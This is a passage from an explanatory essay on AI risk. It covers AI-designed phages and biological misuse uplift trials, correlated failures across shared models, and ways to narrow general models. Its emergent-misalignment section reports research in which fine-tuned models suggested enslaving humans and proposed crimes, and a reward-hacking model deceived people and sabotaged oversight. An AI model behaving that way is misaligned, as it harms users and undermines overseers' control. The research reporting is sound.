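GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* identifies what a narrow tool might add. Chatbots mainly lower the skill that misuse requires, whereas some biological tools could advance the science itself and make deadlier attacks possible. A formula from Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, helps to show why this matters. For each kind of attack, they calculate:

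expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose people make 10 attempts a year, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and each success kills 1,000 people. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year. A chatbot that doubled both the number of attempts and the chance of success would raise it to 40. A design tool that left both unchanged but increased the deaths from each success to a million would raise it to 10,000.

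These numbers are invented. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biology too limited to support real ones. But the example shows that existential risk depends heavily on the last term. If no weapon within reach could kill more than a few thousand people, more frequent attacks would be terrible but would not threaten humanity's survival. A narrow tool that made the worst possible attack deadlier could matter more for existential risk than a general chatbot that helped beginners do what experts can already do.

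### What specialised tools have done

The best-known demonstration comes from chemistry. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that in under six hours, drug-discovery software had generated about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. They made none of the molecules, so the study does not show how many of the new ones would have been toxic or even possible to make. A chemical poison can't spread from person to person, which limits the harm from any single attack.

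The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), an assessment by a committee of scientists in the United States, found a similar limit for biological toxins. It considered three design problems in increasing order of difficulty:

| Design problem | What the committee found in 2025 | Possible scale of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Toxins and other single molecules | Tools could already design them | Probably local |
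| Making an existing pathogen more harmful | Tools might predict a few relevant features, but data were too scarce to do much more | Epidemic or pandemic |
| Designing a virus from scratch | No tool could do it, and the committee knew of no data that could train one | Epidemic or pandemic |

The committee added that AI tools do not necessarily make it easier to turn a design into a physical organism. Its conclusions weaken a simple version of the argument from narrow expertise, because the tools were best at the designs that could do the least damage.

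The last row quickly became outdated. In August 2026, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, reported the first working genomes designed entirely by AI. Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers used Evo 1 and Evo 2, models that learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text, and trained them further on about 15,000 relatives of a well-studied phage. According to The New York Times (2026), the models generated 700,000 candidates, and the researchers chose 285 to make in the lab. Sixteen of these, or 5.6%, produced viable viruses.

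Some of the 16 multiplied faster than the natural phage. King and colleagues also tested a mixture of the new phages on bacteria that had become resistant to the natural one. The mixture quickly overcame the resistance, while a comparable mixture of natural phages did not. The researchers hope that such mixtures could treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

Whether this refutes the National Academies depends on what counts as designing a virus from scratch. The researchers started from a natural template, and Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford, told The New York Times that the new viruses tended to be very similar to natural ones. The committee was also mainly concerned with viruses that could cause epidemics. It had recommended that officials assess the risk of biological weapons if a model could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus". Phages are viruses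 that replicate, so the result comes close to meeting this condition, but the method fails 94% of the time, which is too often to call it predictable.

Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI designs functional bacteriophages from scratch* that the risk was lower than with ordinary language models, because scientists had to test each genome in the laboratory and few worked. This is a good reason to doubt that an amateur could use such a model alone. It is less reassuring about a well-equipped laboratory, since the researchers needed only 285 attempts to get 16 successes. Nobody knows whether the success rate would be similar for other viruses.

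To keep Evo from designing anything dangerous to humans, its developers left viruses that infect people out of its training data, along with similar viruses that infect other animals, plants and fungi. This hardly reduced the number of things the model could do. Evo 2 learned from organisms across the whole tree of life, and the International AI Safety Report counts it as general-purpose AI. Smith, Rose and colleagues, however, describe biological tools in general as "narrow but highly capable" in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*. A model that knew only about dangerous human viruses would be much narrower than Evo 2 and much more worrying, so the risk of misuse can depend more on which subjects a system has mastered than on how many.

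Anyone can download Evo 2 for free. Brian Hie, who created Evo 2, acknowledges in Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026) that people could misuse modified versions. He argues that existing pathogens are still the greater risk, because they are easier to get and to produce than AI designs. He is probably right about most people who might attempt an attack today, but his argument doesn't cover an expert who wants something worse than nature has produced, which is the case that matters most for existential risk.

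### How risky the tools are as a group

A wider assessment suggests that biological tools differ greatly in how dangerous they are. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a Global Risk Index of 57 leading tools, which the research organisation compiled with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Reviewers rated 13 of the tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning that each needed a closer look. The other 29 got neither rating. Since all 57 are specialised, a regulator can infer very little about a tool's potential for misuse from the fact that it is specialised.

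Eight of the 13 tools in the highest category were fully open source. In a wider survey of 375 biological tools, only 3% had any safeguards. Openness is a problem for the view that regulators should look at how people use a system, even if use determines the risk. A company that runs a chatbot can watch for suspicious requests, but nobody can watch what people do with a program they have downloaded.

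The ratings are expert judgements about what the tools could do and how easy they are to get. They don't measure whether anyone could use the tools to cause harm. RAND itself describes existing assessments as mostly static. That is a serious weakness in a field that went from no working AI-designed genomes to 16 in one study.

### What general models add for beginners

Researchers have measured uplift from general models more directly, by giving the models to some people and not others. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest such trial in a real laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though none involved a dangerous pathogen. The researchers randomly assigned 77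 of them to use leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so refusals by those filters cannot explain the results.

Only four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%, so they overestimated both how well beginners would do and how much the models would help.

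However, so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. If the models had doubled the odds of success, from about 7 in 100 to about 12 in 100, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Combining the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models made success less likely, to 2.62. People with the models also got further through the work, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

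The participants did not find the models especially useful. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Over the eight weeks, confidence in the models fell among participants who had access to them and rose among those who did not.

On a computer, the result was very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to language models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times the accuracy, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy was actually about 3.4 times as high. Novices with models did better than human experts, who had used the internet but no AI, on three of the four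 tests with expert results.

The models often scored higher alone than with a novice in charge. In one set of problems, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, and access to the models made no clear difference. This suggests that the models helped partly by finding and explaining information, so they may be less useful to someone who already knows where to look.

The two trials are compatible because they measured different parts of the work. Answering a question about an experiment takes knowledge, while doing the experiment also takes practical skill, and a project fails if either is missing. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and tested the tasks separately, so even their trial did not show whether a beginner could set up a laboratory, get the materials and complete a whole project. Both trials used models from 2025, which are well behind those of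 late 2026.

Other trials are largely inconclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares published studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Two other laboratory trials had only eight and ten participants. One found no evidence of uplift, and the other found a trend in favour of AI that was too weak to rely on. A 2024 trial by Anthropic with 30 experts found no significant uplift from Claude 3.

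Developers have acted without waiting for better trials. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic put extra protections on Claude Opus 4.8 because it could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known kinds of biological weapon. Anthropic judged that the model did not reach the higher threshold of helping experts to pursue new kinds. That threshold covers roughly the same danger as Transformer's case of an expert with a specialised model. None of these trials tested that danger, because none measured how much more an expert can do with a biological design tool.

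### Language models with specialised tools

A malicious user could combine a general model with specialised software. In the laboratory trial, language models often gave wrong answers when a task required exact work with genetic sequences, which specialised software does well. But choosing the right program and interpreting its output usually requires an expert. According to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, language-model agents can already do some of the work of choosing and running several biological tools. That may reduce the expertise people need to use them.

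In *DRYLAB-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect of combining general models with specialised tools. They gave 15 leading language models 30 problems that asked for potentially harmful changes to proteins. Each model proposed single changes, first by itself and then after up to four rounds of work with six specialised tools. The researchers scored most of the proposals by looking them up among 187,695 existing laboratory measurements and estimated the rest by computer, so nobody had to make anything dangerous.

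A score of 0 means a proposal was as risky as the average measured change, and a score of 1 means it was one standard deviation riskier. Across all the models, the average score rose from 0.359 without the tools to 0.475 with them. If the measurements followed a bell curve, a proposal with the average score would be riskier than 64% of the measured changes without the tools and 68% with them. The share of proposals in the riskiest tenth of measured changes rose from 21.4% to 23.5%, while random guessing would give 10%. The models' own knowledge therefore accounted for most of their advantage over guessing, and the tools added a little.

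The change varied widely between models. Scores rose for 13 of the 15 models and fell slightly for the other two. Claude Opus 5's score barely changed, from 0.378 to 0.383. Claude Fable 5 had the largest gain, from 0.287 to 0.754, but it refused 87 of the 90 requests, so the gain is based on only three answers. Five models refused nothing. When the researchers counted every refusal as 0, the overall average was lower and rose less, from 0.249 to 0.317. Refusal training can thus matter more than access to tools.

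Models that started with lower scores tended to gain more, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the tools lift weaker models towards a common ceiling. Chance could produce the same pattern, because a model that scores unusually low by chance in the first round will tend to score higher in the second even if the tools do nothing.

The experiment also leaves out the comparison that would say most about narrow systems:

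| | Without specialised tools | With specialised tools |
|---|---|---|
| Without a language model | 0 (the average measured change) | Not tested |
| With a language model | 0.359 | 0.475 |

If the tools alone scored 0.475, the language model would add nothing to the quality of the designs. If they scored 0.116, each would contribute separately. If they scored 0, the tools would be useful only to something that already understood the problem. Restricting the tools would remove the larger part of the risk in the first case, but leave most of it in the last. Wang and colleagues left out a tools-only condition because ranking a ready-made list of changes is a different task from proposing one. That is reasonable in a study of language models, but without that condition their result can't show whether combining general and specialised systems creates more danger than the sum of their separate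 effects.

The models had more reasoning time when they used the tools, which could explain some of the gain. A separate run with extra rounds but no tools averaged 0.371, which suggests that extra time alone did little, but its results varied too much to be conclusive.

Even if a language model did not improve a design, it could change who can produce one. A specialist might get the same score using the tools without help, but a beginner probably would not. The general model would make a set of narrow tools usable as a single broad system, as the coordinating program does in Drexler's collection of services.

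### From a laboratory result to extinction

These studies cover only a small part of what a biological catastrophe would involve:

| Study | Type of system | What success meant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues | Specialised, in expert hands | A new virus that infects bacteria | 16 of 285 designs |
| Hong and colleagues | General, in beginners' hands | Completing three laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
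| Zhang and colleagues | General, in beginners' hands | Correct answers on a computer | Over 17% with AI, about 5% without |
| Wang and colleagues | General with specialised tools | Riskier single changes to proteins | 0.475 with tools, 0.359 without |

The designers of a pandemic would have to go much further, getting materials without attracting attention, carrying a project from start to finish and producing something that spread between people. None of the four studies tests any of these steps. Wang and colleagues make no claim about living organisms, and they measured only single changes, although several changes together can behave quite differently from each one alone. They also point out that a more realistic test would create the danger it was meant to measure. Evidence about the later steps will therefore probably always be indirect.

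A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors could never recover. It would still be a serious risk factor, since governments struggling with it would be less able to deal with a war or a dangerous AI system. To cause extinction directly, a disease would have to reach almost everyone, including isolated communities, despite every attempt to stop it. The studies do not estimate how likely that is. According to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, scientists and policymakers lack a comprehensive understanding of the maximum biological harm that advanced AI models could enable.

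The same tools can also help defenders. The National Academies expect AI to speed up the design of vaccines and treatments and to improve the detection of outbreaks. AI could help DNA manufacturers recognise dangerous orders. If these uses advance faster than misuse, biological AI could reduce the overall risk of a pandemic, even though some tools would make an attack easier.

Much of the risk depends on how long laboratory work remains difficult. The National Academies warn that better automated laboratories could make designs easier to build and test. Most of the beginners in Hong's trial failed at this stage, and it still requires human experts. A general agent that could run both the design tools and such a laboratory would take over much of the work that an expert does in Transformer's argument.

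## What systems share when applications differ

Whether a fault in one AI product can also appear in another depends more on what the products share than on their applications. They may share an architecture, training methods, the weights of a base model or a live service. A biological design tool and a chatbot may have little in common except their neural network architecture. A warehouse robot and a medical assistant do equally different jobs but may both run on the same language model.

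### From architecture to live service

An architecture is the plan of a neural network, which specifies what each layer calculates and how information passes between layers. Most language models use an architecture called the transformer, in which each item in a sequence can draw on information from the others. The items are usually pieces of words, but in some protein models they are amino acids. A model's knowledge is in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, rather than in its architecture. A protein model that starts from random weights and is trained only on proteins therefore gets none of a chatbot's knowledge of persuasion or computers, and none of its goals. But if engineers find a way to train transformers twice as fast, the developers of both systems can use it, so work on general AI can make narrow systems more capable without making them broader.

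Similar training methods can produce similar faults. Reinforcement learning with a flawed reward led a simulated boat to drive in circles, and Anthropic suspects that the same process made some Claude models reckless. But these were separate faults, so correcting the boat's reward would not have fixed Claude.

Applications share much more when they are built on the same weights. The developer of a medical assistant can take a base model that already reads, reasons and writes software, and fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as doctors' notes. A robotics company can train the same base model to turn spoken requests into movements. Both products start with everything the base model learned, including abilities that neither needs. They also inherit its misconceptions and its weaknesses to manipulative wording, unless further training removes them. In *Recourse,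 Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out that these chains of suppliers lack the modular parts and backups that help engineers isolate a failure in other industries. Companies often disclose little about which models their products depend on, so a hospital may not know which model its assistant was built from.

Many applications send requests over the internet to a model on its developer's computers instead of running their own copy, so their failures share timing as well as causes. An outage stops all of them, and an update changes all of them on the same day. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, distinguishes dependence on a shared component, as in recent disruptions at Amazon Web Services and CrowdStrike, from dependence on a shared algorithm, which makes people's errors coincide. A model accessed this way creates both kinds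 of dependence. Its developer can also repair a flaw everywhere at once, which is an advantage over downloaded copies.

| What two systems share | What carries over | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Research progress | Knowledge, abilities and goals |
| Training methods | Similar kinds of fault | The particular faults |
| Weights of a base model | Abilities and flaws | Later training of each copy |
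| Live service | Abilities, flaws, outages and updates | Instructions and access |

### Ten applications with one fault

Suppose that ten applications each fail on 1% of days. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. Now suppose that half of each application's failures come from one shared fault, which occurs on 0.5% of days and makes all ten fail. All ten would then fail together on about one day in 200. Even if the shared fault caused only a hundredth of each application's failures, all ten would fail together on about one day in 10,000.

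Testing the applications one at a time would not reveal this, since each still fails on 1% of days. The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that a stack of safety techniques that each fail 1% of the time is extremely reliable if their failures are independent. Five such techniques would fail together once in ten billion tries. But if an AI monitor runs on the same model as the agent it watches, the two may well miss the same things.

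The example assumes that the shared fault affects every system at once. An outage in a live service does, but a flaw in shared weights may have no effect until a particular input triggers it. A robot and a medical assistant seldom receive the same input on the same day, but an attacker who knew about the flaw could trigger it in both.

### Evidence that systems fail together

Researchers call reliance on the same algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with planting a single crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that it can make decisions worse even when nothing goes wrong with the algorithm. In their model, two companies take turns in random order to hire one person each from the same applicants. Each company can use its own recruiter or an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter but gives both companies the same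 ranking.

An algorithm that is more accurate than a human recruiter can still make hiring worse overall when companies share it. Suppose two companies are hiring, and one applicant is outstanding while the rest are equally ordinary. A recruiter picks out the outstanding applicant 50% of the time, while the algorithm ranks that applicant first 60% of the time and second 12% of the time. If both companies use the algorithm, one of them hires the outstanding applicant 72% of the time. If both use their own recruiters, this rises to 75%, because the second recruiter judges independently and may notice the applicant if the first does not. Yet each company does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does.

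Sharing parts of a system can have a similar effect to sharing all of it. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) divided the rate at which several models all failed the same person by the rate expected if their failures were independent. If two models each fail 10% of people, we would expect both to fail the same person 1% of the time, so an actual rate of 3% gives a score of 3. The researchers trained models to predict facts about people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. Some sets of models learned from the same records, and others from separate samples of the same data. Sharing records generally raised the score but hardly changed the models' individual error rates.

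*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains why retraining on the same data may not help. If one person in 1,000 belongs to a group with unusual records, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and a sample of 5,000 has a 0.7% chance. If the group is missing, every model trained on the sample will lack the same information, however many times developers retrain it. Retraining does help when a failure comes from random choices made during training and the data contain what the model needs.

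Bommasani and colleagues found that systems sharing pretrained weights failed together less often than systems trained from scratch. They had expected the opposite. The systems detected earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some were built on CLIP, a large image model, while others had the same architecture but started from random weights. The researchers suspect that the systems trained from scratch picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, whereas CLIP had already learned from a much larger collection. Because the systems trained from scratch also shared training data, the result does not show that their shared architecture caused the failures.

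Among the systems based on CLIP, those that left its weights unchanged failed together more often than those that retrained all of them. But in tests with RoBERTa, a language model, a method that preserved 99.92% of the original weights led to about as many shared failures as one that changed all of them. Counting shared weights is therefore a poor way to estimate how often systems will fail together.

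Different companies' language models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across different companies and architectures. Using several models may therefore give developers less protection as the models improve.

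Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers with similar jobs, each of which interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the employers ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview, compared with about 20% when each employer used a randomly chosen language model. Some of that 20% were presumably unsuitable, so good recruiters would also have consistently rejected many of them.

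Using many copies of one model adds even less variety. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which ten agents running the same model made forecasts. If N forecasters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their combined forecast is worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters. The group got 67.6% of its forecasts right, slightly less than the 70.2% for a single agent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a higher correlation, 0.77, between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

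Figures like Spiro's can exaggerate how much the models share. If three people each give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors are perfectly correlated, because they are all off by the same amount in the same direction, but none of them has made a mistake. But Spiro reports that the errors of human forecasters correlate much less, usually between 0.1 and 0.3, which suggests that this effect doesn't fully explain the correlation between the models' errors.

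Difficult questions can mislead in the same way. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) argues that the measured amount of monoculture depends on how researchers expect independent systems to behave. For example, two unrelated models might each get 90% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones right. On a test with equal numbers of each, both models would be wrong half the time, so a simple calculation predicts that they will both be wrong on 25% of questions. The real figure is 41%, even though the models share nothing. This problem affects Kim's comparison less, because difficulty alone would not make two models choose the same wrong answer, although a tempting wrong answer could.

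Shared tools can also make people's work alike in some respects but not others. Burtch studied 61,565 programs submitted to public coding contests. Many of them need an arbitrary starting number for their random choices, and programmers have long liked 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. The share of these programs using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 92% by May 2026. Yet the programmers' approaches to the problems showed no clear sign of converging. A shared AI model seems to have the most influence on details that its users don't specify.

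Some philosophers and economists think worries about algorithmic monoculture are overstated. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against relying on the comparison with crops and argue that several common objections to monoculture fail. For example, someone could combine many different algorithms into a single system that performs at least as well as the original variety, and everyone could use it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in one model of a hiring market. These are good reasons not to treat monoculture as bad in itself. But a combined system that runs on a single live service would still stop working for everyone if the service failed, and an electricity grid can tolerate fewer mistakes than a hiring market.

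In the first edition of the International AI Safety Report (January 2025), Bengio warned that widely used models could become "single points of failure", because many sectors rely on a few of them and one fault could reach all those sectors. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* about large numbers of agents built on a few base models. Separately built models may also share flaws.

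The measurements come from quizzes, recruitment, forecasting and similar tasks, and none shows a shared flaw disabling hospitals, banks and power stations together. Such a failure would more plausibly be a risk factor than a direct cause of extinction, since it could remove the backups a society needs during a war or a pandemic. Shared weights could also matter for loss of control. If a base model learned a wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent did, products built on it for very different uses could inherit that goal, though a robot arm would have far fewer ways to act on it than a coding agent.

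### Emergent misalignment

A flaw introduced in one narrow application can also spread to other uses of the same copy of the model. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, named it emergent misalignment, and published their study in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original rarely did. It also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, it sometimes suggested that AI should enslave humans.

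The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers had selected. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the rate was 6% on a broader set of 48 preregistered questions. As controls, Betley's team also trained one model on secure code and another on insecure code that users had requested for a security course. Neither became broadly misaligned, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes. The second control is especially informative because the code had the same flaws, but its author no longer seemed to be deceiving anyone.

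The effect also appears outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about one subject at a time, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Every set of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. After training on wrong advice about cars, the model suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Rewarding another model for wrong answers had a similar effect.

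More realistic training usually had weaker effects. A model that learned to exploit flawed rewards in real coding tasks deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often, but it did not become broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues also reversed the damage from training on insecure code with only about 200 harmless examples.

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to what they call a "toxic persona". Language models learn to imitate many kinds of writer, and training on harmful answers seems to make the model act more like a malicious writer. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that matched this persona. Strengthening the pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

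Nadaf compared this kind of explanation with a simpler one, in which training on bad advice happens to alter parts of the network that also control unrelated behaviour. Nadaf first ran identical text through a smaller model under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and recorded how the model's internal activity differed. Blocking that difference throughout narrow fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the difference to a model without the bad training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. These results support the view that the malicious character is already present in the model and that training on bad advice brings it out.

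However, blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so developers could not simply use blocking as a safeguard. In Nadaf's model, training on code for a security course led to at least as many misaligned answers as training on ordinary insecure code, the opposite of what Betley's team found. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) adds some support for the idea that the cause predates the fine-tuning, since a model's internal activity beforehand helped predict its alignment scores afterwards. But researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread so widely, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), and the rates they report can change substantially with the AI model that judges the answers and the threshold it applies.

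A language model trained on bad car advice can go on to suggest bank robbery because it already knows about both, so its breadth lets a fault spread from one subject to another. A chess engine trained on bad moves would only play bad chess. But the language model's fault stays within that copy and anything built from it. A company that trains its car adviser badly does not affect another company's medical assistant, even if both started from the same base model.

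### Making a general model narrow

Developers could try to remove the abilities they don't need. One method is distillation, which trains a new model to imitate a general one at a single task. If the new model starts from random weights and sees only examples of that task, it should remain narrow, and someone who wanted other abilities from it would have to train them almost from scratch. But developers often start with a smaller general model because it learns faster. That model already has many of the abilities they meant to exclude, and a little retraining may be enough to bring them out.

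Distillation can also pass on unintended traits. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) study "subliminal learning", in which a student model picks up its teacher's misalignment from training data that seem harmless. A company that checked every example for dangerous content could still end up with a misaligned specialized model.

Another method is unlearning, in which developers train or edit a finished model to remove particular knowledge. It is hard to tell whether a model that no longer answers questions about viruses has lost the knowledge or only stopped using it, and a small amount of retraining could restore suppressed knowledge. The second edition of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) still lists durable unlearning, along with tests of whether people can reverse it, as a research priority.

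Nadaf's attempts to remove misalignment after training suggest why unlearning is hard. Three ways of editing the weights all left the misaligned tendency in place. In one case, about 97% of the structure carrying it re-formed in the part of the model that the edit had cleared. These edits targeted a tendency rather than knowledge, so the results are only indirect evidence about unlearning. Narrow unlearning might even cause new problems. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) links the removal of a model's refusals to emergent misalignment.

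Filtering works earlier, by keeping a subject out of the training data. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe careful filtering as "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". This makes sense, because someone who wants to restore the missing knowledge has to obtain the data and train the model on it. A group with enough data and computing power could still do so, and a filtered model might use the knowledge without retraining if it can read documents that contain it. Filtering also does little to reduce generality. Evo 2, for example, remains broad even though its training data excludes viruses that infect people.

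| Method | What may remain | How well it survives retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | The teacher's hidden traits, and any abilities the new model started with | Probably well if the new model started from random weights, less well if it started as a general model |
| Unlearning | Suppressed knowledge | Uncertain; developers have no dependable method |
| Filtering | All other subjects, and whatever the filter missed | Best of the current safeguards for released models, but not permanent |

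### When a label hides a general system

Many companies use none of these methods. They instruct a general model to discuss only parcels or only medical records, and may also block other requests. A product labelled "parcel assistant" is still a general system if it retains the abilities it doesn't need and someone could bring them back with new instructions or a little training.

An examiner could test whether a parcel assistant has kept its base model's general abilities by removing the company's instructions and giving it unrelated tasks. If it failed, the examiner could train it briefly on one of those tasks and compare its progress with that of an untrained network of the same design. If the untrained network needed 100,000 examples to learn to write simple programs and the assistant needed only 200, the assistant must have kept most of what it needed from its base model. A truly narrow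 system would have a much smaller head start.

Product names are a poor guide to the underlying model. Kim and colleagues found that models from Google and Writer, a smaller AI company, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the roughly 3,000 questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the models were related. Records of where a product's weights came from would therefore help even a buyer who has tested the product thoroughly. Laws also differ in how they treat modified models.

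Hidden generality affects different risks in different ways. The risk of misuse depends on whether users can reach the extra abilities. The risk that several products fail in the same way depends more on whether they were built from the same model, and it remains even if nobody can get them to do a second job. Loss of control depends on both what a product has learned and what it can do. A driverless car that runs on a language model might have learned that its operators can switch it off, unlike one trained only on driving data. But it could act on that knowledge only through its steering, its brakes and any networks it was connected to. If the manufacturer later gave the software access to the company's email and computer systems, the product would still be called a driverless car, but it would have many of the same opportunities to act as a general coding agent.

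## Specialised systems in finance, weapons and media

People have already given a great deal of authority to narrow systems, which can do only one job, such as trading shares, warning of missile attacks or choosing which posts billions of people see. These systems could contribute to a catastrophe through the markets, armed forces and governments that rely on them, even though none of them could plan to take over the world.

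### AI as a risk factor

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that AI no more advanced than today's can act as an existential risk factor, a concept they take from the philosopher Toby Ord. The usual example of a risk factor is a war between great powers, which might not itself threaten humanity's survival but could lead the countries involved to use nuclear weapons or develop something worse.

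One of their pathways leads from social media to a pandemic:

1. A company trains its feed algorithm to keep people on the site for as long as possible.
2. Posts that make people angry hold their attention, so the algorithm shows more of them, including many that are false.
3. Voters become more divided and less well informed, and trust public institutions less.
4. When a new disease appears, fewer people accept quarantine, masks or vaccines, and divided legislatures respond slowly.
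5. The disease does more damage than it otherwise would have.

The algorithm needs no knowledge of disease and no goal beyond holding attention. In another pathway, rivalry between states over AI becomes an arms race and makes a nuclear first strike more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call comparisons between AI's effects "speculative at best", but they tentatively rank its effect on relations between states as the most important to study, because tension between states worsens five of the six sources of existential risk they consider.

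*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018) argues that researchers focus too much on hazards, the events that start a disaster, and too little on vulnerability and exposure. If a volcano darkens the sky and ruins harvests, the eruption is the hazard. A country is vulnerable if it has little food in store, and exposed if its farms lie under the ash. Software that helps supermarkets keep only two days' stock could make the country more vulnerable without making an eruption more likely.

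Some invented numbers illustrate how much a risk factor could matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a severe pandemic in the next decade and, if one happened, a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity would never recover. The existential risk is 1 in 10,000. If distrust doubled the chance of never recovering, the risk would rise to 1 in 5,000. Feeds that caused the distrust would account for half of that risk, even though they did not help start the pandemic. The argument depends on the doubling, which nobody has measured.

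Such effects are hard to classify as either accidents or misuse. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, proposed a "structural perspective" for them, with nuclear deterrence as an example. If one country's AI became good at finding a rival's submarines, the rival might put its missiles on higher alert, and the risk of war could rise even though the AI worked as intended.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

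*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes, which come from an abrupt, large-scale event, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh ties decisive existential risk to superintelligence because a single cause would have to reach almost everything people depend on, from factories to power grids, and overcome every attempt to stop it. A superintelligent paperclip maker like Bostrom's could acquire computers and use them to get better at acquiring more, while a trading program has no such way to extend its reach. But Kasirzadeh makes this link partly by convention, following the most influential writers on the subject, and accepts in a footnote that a narrower system with extreme, uncontrollable abilities in one field could also pose an existential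 risk.

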